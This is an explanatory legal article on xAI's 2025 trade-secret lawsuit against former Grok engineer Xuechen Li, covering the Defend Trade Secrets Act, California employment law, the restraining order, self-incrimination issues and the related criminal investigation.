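# xAI v. Xuechen Li: the alleged theft of Grok trade secrets

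## The parties and the law that governs the dispute

On 28 August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok model shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. xAI sued OpenAI the following month. Judge Rita Lin, who has both cases, dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend, and xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the suit against Li, the court has issued a temporary restraining order (a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing), but no final ruling on whether he broke the law has been reported.

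### Li, xAI and OpenAI

Li earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford University in 2024. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he joined the company on 26 February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on developing and training Grok. xAI says he had access to, and responsibility for, components across its entire technology stack, the software used to build and run the model. In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI described him as a senior engineer in charge of Grok 4's reinforcement learning and post-training, the stages that shape a model's behavior after its initial training.

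On his first day Li signed a confidentiality agreement, which requires him to keep company information secret during and after his employment and to return it when he leaves. He accepted a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2025 but never worked there, because OpenAI withdrew the offer.

xAI entered the market in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its complaint it puts OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at over 80 percent and calls Grok 4, then its newest release, arguably the most advanced AI model in the world. These are a litigant's claims, and they serve a legal purpose, since a trade secret must have economic value and xAI wants to show how much a dominant rival would gain from its methods. OpenAI's lawyers tell the story the other way round. In OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025), they wrote that xAI's staff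 were "leaving in droves" and that Musk was using lawsuits to frighten them out of changing jobs.

Musk and xAI were already in court against OpenAI before Li resigned. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly abandoning its original mission to benefit humanity. xAI joined him as a plaintiff and asked for an injunction against various OpenAI business activities, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. OpenAI countersued Musk for harassment in April 2025, as Blake Brittain of Reuters noted when the Li case began. On 25 August, three days before suing Li, xAI filed an antitrust suit in Texas against Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of monopolizing the market for AI chatbots on Apple devices. That case was still running in February 2026, when OpenAI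 (2026) filed a motion to compel. Musk's suit against Altman failed because a jury found that he had filed it too late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

This history is not part of a trade secret claim, but it can affect whether a court awards legal fees. Under the federal statute, a judge may order a plaintiff who sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, and OpenAI pleaded in October 2025 that xAI had sued in bad faith. Such awards are rare, and Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, points to a 2019 decision, *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry*, in which the Ninth Circuit reversed one because even a meritless claim does not justify a fee award without evidence of an improper motive. Tishler has followed the xAI case in a series of posts that includes Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

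### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires

xAI brought its trade secret claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the federal statute that lets the owner of a trade secret sue over its misappropriation. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it needs no registration, and it lasts only as long as the secrecy does.

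xAI claims this protection for nearly everything it develops, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, tuning methods and system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. As evidence of reasonable measures it lists background checks, security training, disk encryption and the confidentiality agreements that every employee signs.

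Such a broad claim is open to dispute. Tishler warns that some information about a leading AI system will not qualify as a trade secret even if its owner keeps it confidential, because people in the field already know it or could readily work it out. The defendant does not have to prove that they could readily work it out. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reported that a split Ninth Circuit panel overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial court had wrongly put that burden on the defendant.

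To win under the DTSA, an owner must show that it has a valid trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. xAI can probably show this, since customers across the United States use Grok over the internet. Most of the argument in both suits is about misappropriation. A defendant misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent, in each case with the knowledge the statute requires.

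Taking a secret is therefore actionable on its own. "Improper means" include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a person who steals a file has misappropriated it even if they never open it. The law is less simple when an employee already had permission to see the file, as Li did because xAI gave him access for his job. xAI argues that he still acquired the secrets improperly, because copying them to storage he personally controlled was theft and a breach of his duty to keep them secret.

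Merely holding a trade secret is not misappropriation. Judge Lin applied that rule in June 2026 in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She added that acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct, so a company that passively receives a secret has not acquired it. She reasoned that if passive receipt were enough, the law would come dangerously close to punishing possession itself.

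Use means applying the secret, for example by building it into a product, and in AI it may be the hardest of these to prove. When a salesperson takes a customer list to a competitor, the competitor starts calling the customers, but a training method leaves no such visible trail. As Tishler points out, even the developers of large models cannot fully explain how particular inputs produce particular capabilities, and an outsider cannot see the rival's code or training records until a court orders disclosure.

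Circumstantial evidence can sometimes support a claim that a company used another's trade secrets. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car case in the same federal district, a start-up demonstrated advanced driving capabilities ten weeks after a key employee had left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that no one could have developed them independently in that time, and the court found this sufficient to support a preliminary injunction. The inference would be weaker between two leading AI companies, because both frequently release new capabilities.

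The knowledge requirement matters most for a new employer. If a recruit discloses a former employer's secret, the new company is liable only if it knew or had reason to know both that the information was a trade secret and that the recruit had obtained it improperly or was breaching a duty by sharing it. (It can also be liable if it knew that the disclosure was a mistake.) The former employer can therefore have a strong claim against the engineer who copied its files but no claim against the company that hired the engineer.

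### California's rules on changing jobs

In many US states, an employer can ask staff to agree not to work for a competitor for a period after they leave. California treats these non-compete agreements as void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. xAI relies on Li's promises about confidential information, which California enforces, and does not allege that he signed a non-compete.

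An employer without a non-compete might still try to restrict a former employee's new job by invoking the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which courts in a number of other states accept in some form. Under this doctrine, a person who moves to a sufficiently similar job will unavoidably use the old employer's secrets. A court that accepts the argument can restrict the new job without proof that the employee took, disclosed or used anything.

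California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a dispute over a sales executive who left a lock company for a competitor. According to Tishler's summary, the court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect turn an ordinary employment agreement into a covenant not to compete, which the state's public policy forbids, and would bind employees to a restriction they had never agreed to.

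In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), Silvaco, a maker of chip-design software, alleged that another software firm had built Silvaco's stolen source code into its products. It sued Intel, a customer of that firm, for running them. The Court of Appeal ruled for Intel. It held that possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, and reasoned that to "acquire" something ordinarily means to act with the aim of getting it, not to receive it inadvertently. It also declined to treat running a finished program as use of the secret source code behind it. The decision helps a company that did nothing to obtain a secret, so it has featured in the suit against OpenAI. It would help Li less, because it does not protect someone who copies files deliberately.

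Both are state court decisions on state law, and xAI's trade secret claims are federal. California's rules still bear on them in two ways.

The DTSA itself leaves room for California's policy against non-competes. xAI's complaint quotes the provision that lets judges forbid "any actual or threatened misappropriation", but under the same provision they may not stop a person from entering into an employment relationship. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on what the person knows, and the order may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. The restraining order against Li shows how a court can work within these limits. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Lin barred him from generative AI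 work at any competitor only until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files, whereas a non-compete would have kept him out whether or not he held any files.

Federal judges also look to California decisions to interpret "acquisition" under the DTSA, because California's trade secret act uses the same language. Judge Lin cited *Silvaco* when she held that passive receipt is not enough. *Silvaco* does not bind her on a federal statute, however, and xAI has a competing authority in *JustMed v. Byce* (2010). In that case the Ninth Circuit, interpreting Idaho's trade secret act, relied on a dictionary definition under which to acquire something is to come into possession or control of it. Judge Lin read *JustMed* as leaving open the difference between active and passive acquisition. The Ninth Circuit, which now has xAI's appeal, could read it differently.

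OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), have also used the rule in *Whyte*, describing xAI's original complaint against OpenAI as an inevitable disclosure case under another name. That description fits the allegations about employees who had access to secrets and then changed jobs, but it fits those about Li less well because xAI accuses him of copying files.

### The other claims against Li

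The DTSA claim is one of five that xAI brought against Li. Two others are for breach of the confidentiality agreement and breach of the termination certificate. Li signed the certificate on 1 August 2025, his last day, stating that he had returned all xAI material. The remaining two are for fraud and for violation of a California statute on unauthorized copying of computer data. The contract claims cover more information than the trade secret claim because the confidentiality agreement protects any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. xAI could therefore win damages over a file Li kept, even if it failed to prove that the file was a trade secret.

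xAI did not sue Li under California's trade secret act, but that act could still affect the case. OpenAI argued in its own defense that the act displaces any other state-law claim that depends on trade secret misappropriation, even when the plaintiff never invokes it. If Li made the same argument, the fraud and computer-data claims would be the exposed ones, since the act expressly preserves contractual remedies.

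### An invented example

Suppose an engineer, Ana, spends two years improving chatbot training at one California company, then takes nearly the same job at a competitor. She became a better engineer at the first company, and she remembers in a general way what worked. Her old employer cannot stop the move or win damages on those facts, however similar the jobs are.

If an employee copies the company's secret training code to a personal account in her last week, she has probably misappropriated a trade secret by acquiring it improperly, and she has broken her confidentiality agreement, even if she never looks at the code again. If she copies only an internal document that is confidential but has no value as a secret, her old employer may have only the contract claim.

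Ana's new employer is not liable merely because it hired her while the code sat in her account. It is liable if a manager asked her to bring the code, or if her team builds it into a product knowing where it came from. If Ana describes her past work in an interview and lets a secret slip, the company is liable only if its interviewers knew or should have known that they were hearing a secret. On Judge Lin's reading of the DTSA, they must also have done something to obtain it. She held that asking a candidate about previous projects does not count, because otherwise any employer who asked would risk a lawsuit.

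## What xAI says Li took and how it found out

Most of what follows is xAI's version of events, from the complaint it filed on 28 August 2025. Li did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). His silence is weak evidence about whether the account is true, since he had already hired a criminal defense lawyer and the FBI had searched his home the day before.

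### From the stock sales to the resignation

Li's pay included shares and stock options. xAI says it arranged a sale of some of his shares in June 2025 for more than $4.7 million, and he received the cash on 23 July. He then persuaded the company to arrange a second sale, for $2.2 million. xAI says it agreed because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. He received that money on Friday 25 July, bringing his total to about $7 million.

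xAI alleges that on the same day, Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage he controlled. It calls the destination his "Personal System", which it defines to cover any physical or online storage, and does not name a device or service. xAI says he tried to hide the copying by deleting records of his activity and disguising the files. He resigned on Monday 28 July.

The timing suggests that Li waited for the money from his stock sales before he acted, and xAI clearly wants readers to draw that inference. But none of its claims depends on the sales, and it does not allege that they were improper or ask for the money back.

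In the termination certificate of 1 August, Li stated that he had searched diligently for company material, returned all of it and complied with the confidentiality agreement. He also promised that if he had used a personal computer, server or email account for company information, he would give xAI a copy of it, delete his own and let the company check. He could have disclosed the copies then, but xAI says he kept them.

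### When Li accepted OpenAI's offer

The accounts differ on when Li accepted OpenAI's offer, and xAI's complaint is itself inconsistent. In one paragraph, xAI says Li had accepted the offer, with a start date of 19 August, before he resigned on 28 July. In another, it says he was still "engaged in discussions" to join OpenAI when he signed the certificate on 1 August. In its answer to xAI's later suit, OpenAI (2025) said it sent Li an offer on 28 July and that he accepted by 1 August.

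Musk wrote on X that Li "accepted an offer at OpenAI and then uploaded our entire codebase!" NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* includes the post, but its headline is wrong that Li joined the company. According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI's September complaint against OpenAI also put the acceptance before the copying. If OpenAI's dates are right, Li had no offer from it to accept on 25 July, although the two sides could have reached an informal understanding by then.

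Whether Li copied the files before or after he agreed to join OpenAI makes little difference to the case against him, because improperly copying a trade secret is misappropriation even if the person has no new job lined up. The order matters more for OpenAI, because it is easier to suspect that the company wanted the files if Li had already agreed to join when he copied them.

### Discovery, admissions and a missing password

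xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software. It emailed Li a demand letter the same day. The letter told him to return and delete the data, describe in writing what he had taken, and give xAI access to his storage. It also asked whether he had disclosed or used any of the information.

Li met xAI on 14 and 15 August at the Redwood City office of its law firm, Winston & Strawn, with his criminal lawyer present. According to xAI, he admitted that he had intentionally taken files and tried to hide it, and that he understood how serious this was. xAI says he also handed over a handwritten statement containing these admissions.

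On this basis xAI calls the facts "beyond dispute". If Li did admit taking the files, that would be strong evidence that he broke the confidentiality agreement. It would not settle whether the files contained trade secrets, which depends on what was in them and how well xAI had protected them. In one paragraph xAI says Li admitted misappropriating trade secrets, but it never quotes his handwritten statement, so it is unclear whether those were his words or xAI's legal description. xAI does not say that Li admitted giving the files to OpenAI or anyone else.

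The two sides kept negotiating over the weekend. Li let xAI hold two of his laptops and his phone on condition that it did not open them, and on 18 August he signed an authorization for its experts to copy and search his devices and accounts. Besides the missing files, the authorization allowed xAI to look for any communications or notes about its competitors, AI or Li's field of work in general, and to delete any confidential information it found. Li agreed to provide every password the experts needed and not to change any of them until at least 15 September. xAI says it held off suing because he appeared to be cooperating.

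The arrangement broke down over access to Li's accounts. xAI says that Li left out the password for the most important account, where he had uploaded the files, and that he had changed that password on 11 August after receiving the demand letter. Its experts also found accounts he had not disclosed, including some to which he had uploaded other xAI material, which xAI describes only as "potentially" confidential. Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts.

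xAI treats that reply as further deceit. A person can forget a week-old password, but it is harder to believe that Li also forgot several accounts he had used recently, if xAI is right that he had. The effect was that xAI sued without having had full access to Li's storage. This limited what it could find out about where the files had gone.

### What the files were

The complaint contains very little about what Li took. xAI describes the secrets as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT" and other products, and says they relate to Grok. It does not name a file or say how many Li copied. It lists model weights, training data and system prompts among the kinds of secret it owns, but does not say that Li took any of these. It mentions computer code only when quoting lists from the two documents Li signed.

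Some vagueness is normal, because trade secrets lose their legal protection if a company discloses them in a public filing. xAI also said it was still investigating. But xAI could have been more specific without revealing its secrets, as it was in its October 2025 amended complaint against OpenAI. According to Tishler's summary for Beck Reed Riden, that complaint identified Grok's source code, its training and fine-tuning processes, and its tokenization methods, which determine how text is split into the units a model processes. It also covered data center designs and business plans, though some of those allegations concern other former employees.

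Tishler notes that a growing number of courts require a plaintiff to identify its trade secrets with "sufficient particularity", so that the defendant knows what to answer. The August complaint was open to the objection that it did not do this. Li could hardly argue that information was already well known in the field if xAI had not said what the information was.

The complaint did not claim that Li took everything, but Musk did within days, in his post on X. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that by a court hearing on 2 September, Li stood accused of stealing the "entire code base". xAI then named source code in the suit it filed against OpenAI on 24 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). This is a much more serious accusation than the August complaint's, because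 an AI company's code base contains the software it uses to train and run its models, though not necessarily the weights that training produces.

Judge Lin later wrote that Li had transferred xAI's source code to his personal devices, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She was ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case on the ground that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not support a legal claim. She therefore had to assume that xAI's factual allegations were true, and made no finding that they were.

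### What a rival could have gained

xAI says the files could spare a competitor such as OpenAI years of engineering work and billions of dollars in research costs. It offers no calculation for this. It does say that it has invested billions in its intellectual property, including what Li took, but the cost of developing all of it is a poor guide to the value of an unspecified part. A company that already had a leading model would probably also save less than a newcomer.

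xAI does not allege in this complaint that OpenAI received the files, or that Li sent them to anyone. It writes only of what competitors "could" do with them. Bloomberg Law pointed out at the time that OpenAI was not a defendant and that xAI did not allege Li had ever worked there. xAI had asked Li in its demand letter whether he had disclosed anything, and it reports no answer to that question.

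OpenAI says that it did not ask Li to take any code, and that he never transferred any to OpenAI or told the company he had any. It also says its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI what information was missing so that OpenAI could check for it, and that xAI sued without answering. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but nothing in the August complaint conflicts with its denial.

xAI can win against Li without proving that the files reached a competitor. Proving a large loss would be harder. xAI says it has suffered lost business, a weaker competitive position and damage to its reputation, and it would struggle to show much of this if the files never left Li's own storage.

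### The five claims and what xAI wants

The complaint's cover page lists four claims instead of five, because it combines the two for breach of contract.

| Claim | Main fact alleged | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the confidentiality agreement | Li copied files to personal storage and did not return or delete them when he left | Injunction and damages |
| Breach of the termination certificate | Li promised on 1 August to return and delete company information, but kept it | Injunction and damages |
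| Misappropriation under the DTSA | Li acquired trade secrets by copying them improperly | Injunction, compensatory and punitive damages |
| Violation of California Penal Code § 502 | Li knowingly took and copied data from xAI's computers without permission | Injunction, compensatory and punitive damages, legal fees |
| Fraud | Li falsely stated on 1 August that he had returned everything, and xAI relied on this | Injunction, compensatory and punitive damages |

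xAI does not say how much money it wants, and leaves the amount to be proved at trial. Its general list of remedies includes triple damages. Under the DTSA, a court can add up to twice the proven loss if the misappropriation was "willful and malicious", and xAI uses those words in the first paragraph of its complaint.

Li had permission to use xAI's computers, but § 502, as xAI quotes it, covers anyone who knowingly accesses data and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" it. xAI can therefore argue that Li was allowed to open the files for his work but not to copy them for himself.

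The timing of the alleged copying weakens xAI's fraud claim. xAI says it relied on the termination certificate by letting Li leave without investigating him. But he had allegedly copied the files a week before he signed, so the certificate cannot have caused the copying. xAI would need to show that the false statement did some further harm, perhaps because xAI lost ten days in which it could have recovered the files.

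xAI also asked for emergency orders. It wanted Li to surrender his devices and accounts for 14 days, list every place where he had kept its information, and accept a temporary bar on generative AI work at competitors. To obtain such orders a plaintiff normally has to show a risk of harm that money cannot repair. xAI could point to the confidentiality agreement, in which Li had accepted that any breach would cause "immediate and irreparable injury". Judge Lin largely agreed to the requests on 2 September, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

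### xAI's safeguards and the 17-day delay

xAI must show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so its own security is part of the case. Besides the training, background checks and disk encryption, xAI says it has a dedicated security team and a written security policy. It uses NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information held outside government systems, as its baseline. It also reports SOC 2 Type II compliance, which means an outside auditor has examined how its controls worked over a period of time.

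Several of these measures do little against an insider. Disk encryption, for example, protects data if a laptop is stolen, but not from an engineer who is logged in. The monitoring software was more relevant, and xAI says it was meant to prevent data from leaving the company as well as to detect it. The software logged the copying on 25 July but evidently did not stop it, and xAI did not notice until 11 August, 17 days later and ten days after Li's last day. xAI does not explain the delay.

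Li's resignation gave xAI an obvious reason to check his recent activity. He gave notice on 28 July and stayed until 1 August, so a check that week might have uncovered the copying while he still worked there. xAI says it relied on his signed statement because it trusted him as one of its first employees. That explanation helps its fraud claim, which requires reasonable reliance, but may make it harder to show that xAI guarded its secrets carefully, which it also has to do.

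The delay probably does not defeat the trade secret claim. The law requires only reasonable security measures, and if every successful theft proved that the owner's security was inadequate, no owner could sue a thief. A defendant could still use the delay to argue that xAI's security was weaker in practice than on paper. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's October complaint against OpenAI described further controls, including limits on external data transfers and monitoring of unusual downloads. If those controls were in place in July, the delay is harder to explain, because they should catch a large upload to an engineer's personal account.

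OpenAI disputes that xAI's security met industry standards. It says xAI has staff use messaging apps on their personal phones for work, does not secure those phones, and in some cases kept sending company information to employees after they left. If that is true, xAI would have trouble claiming that anything it sent this way was secret. These practices would matter less for source code, unless xAI was equally careless with it.

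## The restraining order, Li's response and the criminal investigation

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI emergency relief on 2 September 2025, five days after the company sued. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) sets out the terms. By then the FBI was investigating Li, so anything he told xAI might also help prosecutors, and the parties were soon arguing over how much he had to reveal.

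### What the order required

Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that forensic examiners could look for xAI's confidential information and delete it. He had to supply his passwords and, if he had forgotten one, as his lawyer had told xAI, help the company reset it. The order also required him to return any paper copies and list every place, physical or electronic, where he had ever kept or opened xAI's information.

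Judge Lin barred Li from possessing, using, disclosing or deleting that information, so he had to leave the deletion to the examiners, who could first record what he had. The ban on deleting also covered emails, text messages and traces of activity on his devices, which could show where the files had gone. Li had to surrender the devices and accounts for at most 14 days, but a separate clause barred him from logging in to them for as long as the order ran.

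The order barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor of xAI, and from discussing generative AI with those companies' staff, suppliers, consultants or customers. Read literally, it barred him from discussing the subject with anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

Both bars were to last until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in Li's possession, so their end depended on xAI. The order set no deadline for that confirmation and no test for when xAI should be satisfied. xAI also had a commercial reason to keep a senior engineer away from a competitor. Li could ask Judge Lin to step in if xAI stalled, and the whole order would expire at 9 p.m. on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it. The deletion condition applied only to the bars on work and communication, not to the whole order, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer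 from sharing tech with OpenAI* reported.

xAI also won permission to start discovery, the stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other, much earlier than usual. Li had seven days to answer written questions under oath and to produce documents. Within ten days he had to sit for a deposition, in which xAI's lawyers would question him under oath. xAI wanted this evidence for the hearing on 7 October, when Judge Lin would consider a preliminary injunction, a longer order that can last until the case ends.

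### What Judge Lin changed

Most of the order repeats the request in xAI's complaint nearly word for word. Judges often edit and sign a draft that the winning side's lawyers supply, so the order's title still includes the word "proposed", followed by "as modified". The phrase "the xAI files uploaded to his Personal System" is therefore xAI's wording, not a finding by the judge. The main differences from the complaint all help Li.

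| Subject | Request in xAI's complaint | Order of 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| New devices and accounts | No provision | Li may get new ones if he moves nothing to them from the old ones |
| Devices and accounts covered | All those Li controls or can access | Only those he created or accessed since he started at xAI |
| Legally privileged material | No provision | Li may withhold it if he lists it and supplies the rest another way |
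| Self-incrimination | No provision | Li may identify by 3 September the parts he refuses to obey on this ground |

Without permission to get new devices, Li could have spent weeks without a phone or an email account. The rule on legally privileged material (confidential communications between a client and a lawyer) also mattered, because Li had been negotiating with xAI through criminal and employment lawyers since mid-August, and their advice could easily have been on the devices xAI wanted to search. Judge Lin suggested that an outside firm could copy the devices and redact the privileged material before xAI saw the rest.

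xAI had asked for one restriction that she did not need to decide in September. Its complaint seeks a permanent injunction against Li's logging in to any device or account he then controlled. If a court granted that as written, he could never again use his existing phone or email.

The order does not require xAI to post a bond, which would compensate Li if a court later found that he should not have been restrained. Li's confidentiality agreement allowed xAI to seek an injunction without one.

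### How much the order says about the merits

Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the court would issue a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law. The two sides also agreed that it could stay in force until 7 October, well beyond the usual two weeks. Judge Lin therefore did not have to choose between two full accounts of what happened in July.

Li's concession is not an admission that he stole trade secrets. A defendant gives up little by agreeing not to use files he has no right to use, whether or not they are trade secrets. To oppose the order, Li would probably have had to give a sworn account of the copying, which a criminal defense lawyer would want to avoid. He gave up more by accepting limits on his work, but by then he was already unlikely to start at OpenAI.

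Judge Lin made a written finding that the evidence met the requirements for a restraining order, and she gave her reasons orally at the hearing. A plaintiff must normally show that it is likely to win. In the Ninth Circuit, however, a plaintiff can sometimes raise serious questions about the merits instead, if refusing the order would hurt the plaintiff far more than granting the order would hurt the defendant.

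Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, goes further and says the order confirms that xAI is likely to succeed on its trade secret claim against Li, but the written order does not say this. It describes xAI's motion as an attempt to stop breaches of the confidentiality agreement, and it protects "Confidential Information" as that agreement defines it, a category much wider than trade secrets. It does not identify any trade secrets. Its text therefore supports xAI's contract claim more clearly than its DTSA claim.

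### The FBI searches

On 27 August, the day before xAI sued, FBI agents with warrants searched Li, his home, his car and a hotel room. According to Beck Reed Riden, whose account draws on Li's court filings, the agents took three phones, several computers, a flash drive, notebooks, bank receipts and keys. xAI's complaint does not mention the searches.

A judge can issue a search warrant only after finding probable cause to believe that agents will find evidence of a crime, which is a much lower standard than proof of guilt. According to Li's filings, the government has told him that he is a "subject" of the investigation. The Justice Department uses that word for someone whose conduct falls within the scope of an investigation. It calls a person a "target" when prosecutors have substantial evidence linking that person to a crime and expect to bring charges. Li's status was serious, but it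 did not mean that prosecutors had decided to charge him.

The searches also complicated the civil case. Li's lawyer told Judge Lin that his client might need access to electronics that agents had seized in order to comply with parts of the order. xAI could not examine those devices either, which would make it harder to confirm that none of its material remained on them.

### Why a list of accounts could incriminate him

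The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to give testimony that could incriminate them, even in civil cases. Judge Lin observed that the bans on using the files, deleting data and working for competitors did not appear to conflict with this protection, since obeying them reveals nothing. She saw a possible conflict in the demands that Li hand over devices and passwords, list his storage and answer questions. She gave him one day to say which of these he would refuse, and gave both sides until 8 September to file arguments of up to ten pages.

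The privilege does not normally cover the contents of files that a person created or copied voluntarily. But handing over a file or naming its location can itself count as testimony. If Li wrote that he had kept xAI's files in a certain account, he would be admitting that the account was his, that the files had been there and that he knew it. Prosecutors would otherwise have to prove each of these points. xAI also wanted to know who else might have received its data, and his answer could lead investigators to new witnesses.

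Li's lawyers argued that xAI had designed its requests to supply a "link in the chain" for law enforcement. The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's test in *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), under which an answer can be privileged if it would provide one link in the evidence needed for a prosecution, even if it would not prove guilt by itself.

A ruling from the same federal district supports part of Li's argument. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2020) let a person named Zhang invoke the privilege against self-incrimination in response to a very broad subpoena from Tesla. He reasoned that Tesla had not limited its requests to information the government already had, so Zhang might have to identify and produce new incriminating material. xAI's demand for every place where Li had ever stored its information has no such limit either, so Li might have to do the same, particularly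 since xAI says it found accounts he had not disclosed.

xAI could reply that Li had little left to protect, because it says he had already admitted taking the files. That is a reasonable point about the copying itself, but much weaker on undisclosed accounts or possible recipients. Statements made outside court also do not normally cost a person the right to stay silent when questioned under oath later. They may still hurt him, since the privilege would not prevent prosecutors from trying to use a handwritten statement that he gave voluntarily to a private company.

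### The order of 9 September and the cost of silence

Judge Lin ruled on 9 September that Li had to attend his deposition and respond to xAI's written requests, but could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination question by question. If xAI thinks a truthful answer would carry no real risk of incriminating him, it can challenge the refusal, and the judge can order Li to answer. xAI could more easily compel an answer about his job title, for instance, than about where he uploaded a file.

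She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties "without further delay". This may help xAI more than questioning Li would, because his privilege does not let him block records that belong to someone else. A storage company might have records of who opened an account and when they logged in. But federal privacy law generally stops such companies from giving the contents of a customer's files to a private litigant without consent. The records might therefore show that Li used an account without showing what was in it.

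Jurors in a civil case, unlike those in a criminal trial, may treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence against him. The Supreme Court held in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) that this is allowed, and it is called an adverse inference. If xAI's lawyers ask Li whether he uploaded files on 25 July and he refuses to answer, a jury may be allowed to infer that he did.

In *Doe v. Glanzer* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that a court may permit this inference only if there is independent evidence of the fact in question, and only if the other side has a substantial need for the information and no less burdensome way to get it. xAI could probably use its security logs to meet the first condition for the copying. It would have more difficulty asking a jury to infer from silence alone that Li gave the files to someone else, because its complaint contains no evidence that he did.

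Li's silence could also prolong the bar on his work. If he refused to identify his accounts, xAI could say it couldn't confirm that its files had been deleted, and the bar would last as long as the order did. But answering might help prosecutors build a case. Judges can avoid this dilemma by pausing a civil suit until a related criminal matter ends, though they are less likely to do so before prosecutors have charged anyone. Judge Lin's order had the evidence-gathering continue.

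### What prosecutors would have to prove

Trade secret theft is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1832. According to Beck Reed Riden, prosecutors must show that the defendant stole or improperly obtained information he knew to be proprietary, that he intended it to be used for someone other than its owner, and that he knew the owner would be harmed. The information must also be a trade secret and relate to a product or service in interstate or international commerce. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

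This is harder to prove than xAI's civil claim. xAI only needs to show that its account is more likely true than not, and it does not have to prove what Li meant to do with the files. Prosecutors would have to prove his intentions beyond a reasonable doubt. But they would not have to show that OpenAI received anything, because the statute refers to the economic benefit of "anyone other than the owner", which can include the person who took the files.

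Sentences in trade secret cases vary widely. Klaus Pflugbeil was sentenced to two years in prison in 2024 after pleading guilty to conspiring to send an American electric vehicle company's trade secrets. Xiaorong You, who took formulas for drink-can coatings, was sentenced to 14 years in 2022, but her convictions included economic espionage, a separate offense that involves benefiting a foreign government. xAI's complaint notes that Li is a Chinese citizen and that "foreign entities" could use its secrets, but it does not accuse him of acting for a foreign government.

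A conviction or guilty plea would make xAI's civil case much easier, because it would largely settle that Li stole trade secrets. An acquittal would help Li less, since xAI could still win under the lower civil standard of proof.

### Where the case stands

The preliminary injunction hearing moved from 7 October to 2 December 2025. The September order let the parties agree on a later date only if they also agreed there was good reason to keep the restraining order in force until then. If they followed that procedure, the restrictions on Li continued at least until December.

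The 2 December hearing date is the last confirmed step in the suit against Li. Up to December 2026, there are no public reports that the hearing took place, or of a preliminary injunction, a pause in the case, a settlement or an answer from Li to the complaint. The court's docket may contain filings that the press has not covered. It is therefore unclear whether a court order still limits Li's work, although his confidentiality agreement continues to bind him.

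Judge Lin has commented on the claims against Li once since then, when she dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", Daily Journal reported. This suggests she thought xAI's allegations against individual employees could be legally sufficient, but she did not rule on them because Li was not a party to that case. Neither that dismissal nor her second, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) covered on 15 June, ended the suit against Li.

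There is also no public report that prosecutors have charged Li or closed their investigation. Trade secret theft, like most federal crimes, has a five-year limit, so the government could bring charges over the alleged copying on 25 July 2025 until the summer of 2030.

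## How the case became a suit against OpenAI

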